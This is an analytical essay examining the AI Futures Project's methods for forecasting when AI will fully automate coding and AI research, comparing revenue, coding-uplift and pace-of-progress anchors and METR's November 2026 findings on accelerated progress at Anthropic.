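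The revenue method starts with a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. The authors then guess the leading developer's annualized revenue when it first has an AC. They use the curve to convert that revenue into an ECI score, and the AI Futures Model to estimate when AI will reach that score.

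If k is the number of ECI points that go with a tenfold increase in revenue, then

ECI at the AC = ECI today + k × log₁₀(revenue at the AC ÷ revenue today)

The August model put the current ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Anthropic, the leader by revenue, had a run rate of about $65 billion at the end of July. If the AC arrives when the leader earns $1 trillion a year (an illustrative figure, not one of the authors' estimates), revenue has to grow 15.4-fold. With k at 15, that growth takes 17.8 points, so the AC would arrive at an ECI of about 179, after about 1.2 years.

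The authors tied revenue to capability, rather than simply extending revenue over time, so that the forecast date would change with the pace of progress. Those 17.8 ECI points would take nearly 1.8 years if a shortage of datacenters slowed progress to 10 points a year, and about seven months if AI sped up research enough to bring 30 points a year.

With k at 15 and ECI rising 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years. The authors expected this growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold annual growth as their median for the current rate. At sixfold growth, k is about 19 and revenue of $1 trillion corresponds to an ECI of about 184.

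The table shows when the leader would reach various revenue levels, starting from $65 billion at the end of July 2026 and growing steadily.

| Revenue at which the AC exists | 10x a year | 6x a year | 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500B | June 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| $1T | October 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| $2T | January 2028 | June 2028 | September 2029 |
| $5T | June 2028 | January 2029 | July 2030 |

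Revenue would take about 1.2 years to reach $1 trillion if it grew tenfold a year, 1.5 years if it grew sixfold and 2.5 years if it grew threefold. The scenario uses threefold growth, which Epoch AI's *AI 2030* also gives as the trend for AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI expected that trend to take revenues past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

Doubling the revenue threshold delays the forecast AC date by less than four months if revenue grows tenfold a year, less than five at sixfold growth, and between seven and eight at threefold. A forecaster can be wrong about the threshold by a factor of two and still get a useful date, as long as revenue keeps growing quickly. Counting Anthropic's starting revenue net of 17% partner fees, rather than gross, moves the date by only about five weeks at sixfold growth.

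Kokotajlo's own forecast gives a rough idea of the revenue threshold he had in mind. He got November 2027 by moving the model's combined date one month earlier, so the model must have given about December. If the revenue anchor alone also gave December, growth of five- to sevenfold a year would put his threshold between about $600 billion and $950 billion. The threshold would be higher if ECI speeds up in the model before then.

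### What could break the curve

The threshold is a guess at the whole company's revenue when its engineering department first has an AC. A company might use an AC internally for months before selling it, and so reach the milestone at a lower revenue than expected. Revenue could also pass the threshold without an AC. In one of their April replies, the authors thought that advertising alone might bring OpenAI $100 billion a year, which would not require better coding.

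Comparing revenue with engineers' pay, as that other April reply suggested, doesn't fully solve this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 20 million software engineers who earn $50,000 each, or $1 trillion in total. An AI that replaced them all might cost a tenth of that, while an AI that made them twice as productive might earn a large share of it without replacing any of them.

The authors assumed five- to sevenfold growth, which would be a slowdown for Anthropic. But the anchor applies to whichever developer leads, and the leader's revenue had recently grown more slowly than that. The leader's run rate went from OpenAI's $6 billion at the end of 2024 to Anthropic's $65 billion in July 2026, which is about 4.5-fold a year. The assumption could still be right, because one fast-growing company could lead for the next few years, whereas the earlier figures include a change of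 leader.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the curve leaves out how much computing power a company devotes to customers and its profit margin for serving them, both of which affect revenue. It also acknowledged that even if both stayed constant, revenue might not rise exponentially with capability. The authors tried to allow for this by choosing a lower growth rate than the past trend.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on serving paying customers rose sixfold, according to its accounts, as serving costs fell from about 88% of revenue to 15%. This suggests that margins deserve a good deal of weight. Better models surely explain part of the change, since customers pay more for them. But serving costs can't fall by that much again, so future growth will have to come from higher prices or from more computing power for customers.

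Since the August forecast, revenue has also grown more slowly than sixfold a year, which would be 57% every three months. Anthropic's run rate grew only about 25% from July to October, equivalent to 2.4-fold a year. Growth in October alone was equivalent to almost fivefold a year, so the summer may have been unusually weak. From $81 billion at the end of October, the leading company would reach $1 trillion in June 2028 at October's pace, or in September 2029 at the pace of the full three months. Three months of data is too little to choose between those dates, but both are later than the table's date for sixfold growth.

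### Why coding uplift counts for more

Each author weighted the three anchors separately, and the model combined the results. The authors gave uplift the most weight, mainly because they thought the level corresponding to an AC was clearer for uplift than for revenue or time horizons. They also expected uplift to follow a steadier trend than time horizons do. They kept time horizons as well because these are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

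The simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. It works with uplift minus 1, the part of programmers' speed that comes from AI, and assumes that this doubles at regular intervals:

time until the AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at the AC at 20x. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. (The full AI Futures Model has a median uplift of 32x at the AC, which would add about three and a half months.)

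The formula's weak point is its starting value for uplift. METR's study found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff gave answers that averaged 4x. The formula gives May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2x and September 2027 with 4x.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned the survey figure because a true fourfold gain would be a reason to shorten forecasts radically. Redwood estimated that AI progress would double once AI made each worker about five times as fast, and thought the AI Futures Project's model would require about eight times. A true fourfold gain in April would therefore have meant that progress was already much faster than usual. METR concluded in November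 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which makes the staff's answers look less exaggerated than they did in the spring.

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is also a judgment. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for this gives about three and a half months. Kokotajlo then lengthened the estimate to five months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought progress was slower.

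For revenue, the uncertainty is mostly in the endpoint. Anthropic's starting revenue is known to within about a fifth, even with the dispute over partner fees, but nobody has observed the revenue of a company with an AC. An error in the starting value or the endpoint can move the date by many months. The authors' preference for uplift makes sense because uplift at least measures help with coding, but its starting value comes largely from people's impressions of their own speed.

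A reader of the August update made a more basic objection, that an AI that multiplies a programmer's output produces nothing without a programmer, and wanted evidence of AIs working independently. The same objection applies to revenue, because most coding revenue so far comes from tools that people supervise. The full model handles this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, including those people now do better. That may well be true, but neither the uplift trend nor the revenue trend can establish it.

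### Three anchors, one set of guesses

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and he saw the agreement as some reason to be more confident. The authors also said they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values.

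The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be, because the same person chose the parameters for all three anchors. Someone who already expects an AC around the end of 2027 may find a threshold of $800 billion more natural than one of $5 trillion, even without calculating the date each implies. His general sense of how big AI companies will be when coding is fully automated probably comes from his existing forecast.

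Even without bias, the anchors would tend to agree when everything is growing fast. At sixfold annual growth, revenue would cross any threshold from $500 billion to $2 trillion between September 2027 and June 2028. Uplift that doubles every five months would also cross different thresholds within a similarly narrow range of dates. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the thresholds are right. The forecast depends most on whether fast growth continues, and all three anchors assume it does.

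The anchors also share a model. Revenue and time horizons are both used to estimate how much capability an AC needs, and the model then uses the same forecasts of computing power and research progress to estimate when that capability will arrive. If those forecasts overestimate the pace of progress, all the dates will be too early. Halstead noted that the model's data on inputs such as computing power hadn't been updated since December, and that he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure, so in this case the shared error would probably make the dates too late.

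The authors' own medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Lifland added time for mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data. He had done the same when AI 2027 came out. The model used then gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, while his own median was 2030. In August he thought his later date looked more accurate. Halstead thought the new model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.

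Their ranges were also wide, so the agreement settled little. Kokotajlo gave a one-in-ten chance that the AC would arrive before January 2027 and the same chance that it would arrive after April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. In a better test of the anchors, a different person would choose the parameters for each one without seeing the others' answers.

### Turning the pace of progress into a date

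Kokotajlo had another method, which uses the pace of progress to stretch the time between the scenario's publication and one of its milestones. With publication at 2025.25 and the scenario's AC at the beginning of 2027,

AC date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ pace

At a pace of 75%, the 1.75 years become 2.33 years and the AC arrives around the start of August 2027, which the authors call mid-2027. At 60%, the 1.75 years become 2.92 years and the AC arrives in early March 2028.

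| Pace of progress | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% (February grading) | December 2027 |
| 75% (Kokotajlo's figure in August) | About 1 August 2027 |
| 90% (top of the August range) | March 2027 |

At 75% of the scenario's pace, real progress in mid-August 2026 had reached the scenario's mid-April point. At that rate, the gap grows by about a week every month.

In February the AI Futures Project also used this method to date later events. In the scenario, AI advances from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take longer, because growth in computing power and research staff would slow before AI could make up for it. Applying a constant pace also assumes that real progress speeds up where the scenario does, so the result isn't evidence that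 the speed-up will happen.

Kokotajlo thought this date agreed well with his other three, and moved his forecast one month earlier because of it. But the pace score already includes revenue and uplift, so the date isn't fully independent evidence. Revenue affected his August forecast twice, through its own anchor and through the score.

The authors were right to average revenue with other measures, because revenue had run well ahead of the coding ability that the scenario paired with it. Anthropic's revenue was advancing at 1.3 to 1.4 times the scenario's pace. Applying the formula to revenue alone would put the AC in July or August 2026, but in August Kokotajlo estimated that AI was only doubling programmers' speed, far short of the 20x he associated with an AC.

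### November 2026: a forecast without revenue

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues published forecasts that put the SAR in 2027, under a title to the effect that the "intelligence explosion" would happen that year after all. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo had given the SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median had been about 2030.

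None of the forecasting methods the authors listed used revenue. Their main new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic's progress, published five days earlier. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

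The extra progress was about 0.9 times the old rate. METR attributed roughly 80% of it to AI, or about 0.7 times the old rate, so the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

The authors then dated the SAR in six ways.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
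|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
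| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that AI can keep improving its own software | During 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only runs in which AI's speed-up is 1.7x in November | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date when the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2x in May. Several methods leave out further acceleration from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier. Most of the six methods use Anthropic's data, and METR's estimate affects several of them, so they don't confirm one another independently.

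That estimate is hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then removed the most important evidence from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Cotra, who now works at METR, said the debate needed far more concrete evidence. Revenue is a less direct measure of research speed, but anyone has been able to look it up since Anthropic's stock market filing.

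Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thought the authors had moved in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam objected to forecasts based on benchmarks, because tests with clear right answers favor tidy tasks over the messy work people do in companies. His criticism applies less to revenue, which depends on customers finding the models useful in that messy work. Naam's findings can't directly contradict METR's about Anthropic, because the company hadn't published data as detailed as he wanted.

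If the authors had updated the revenue anchor in November, it would probably have given a later date than it did in August. METR's result also casts doubt on the curve. If capability rises 1.9 times as fast, the curve raises the annual growth factor to the power of 1.9, so Anthropic's ninefold growth in 2025 should have become about 65-fold. In the ten months after December 2025, Anthropic's run rate grew at an annualized rate of about 14-fold.

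One likely reason is that METR's figures include models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz notes that, judging only by public models, someone could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. Customers can pay only for models that a company sells, and Anthropic was also short of chips to serve its customers. If companies hold back their best models for research, as OpenBrain does in 2027, revenue will become a worse guide to what those models can do just as the companies approach an AC. Slow revenue growth this autumn is therefore a reason to doubt the revenue anchor's August date, but only weak evidence against a SAR in 2027.
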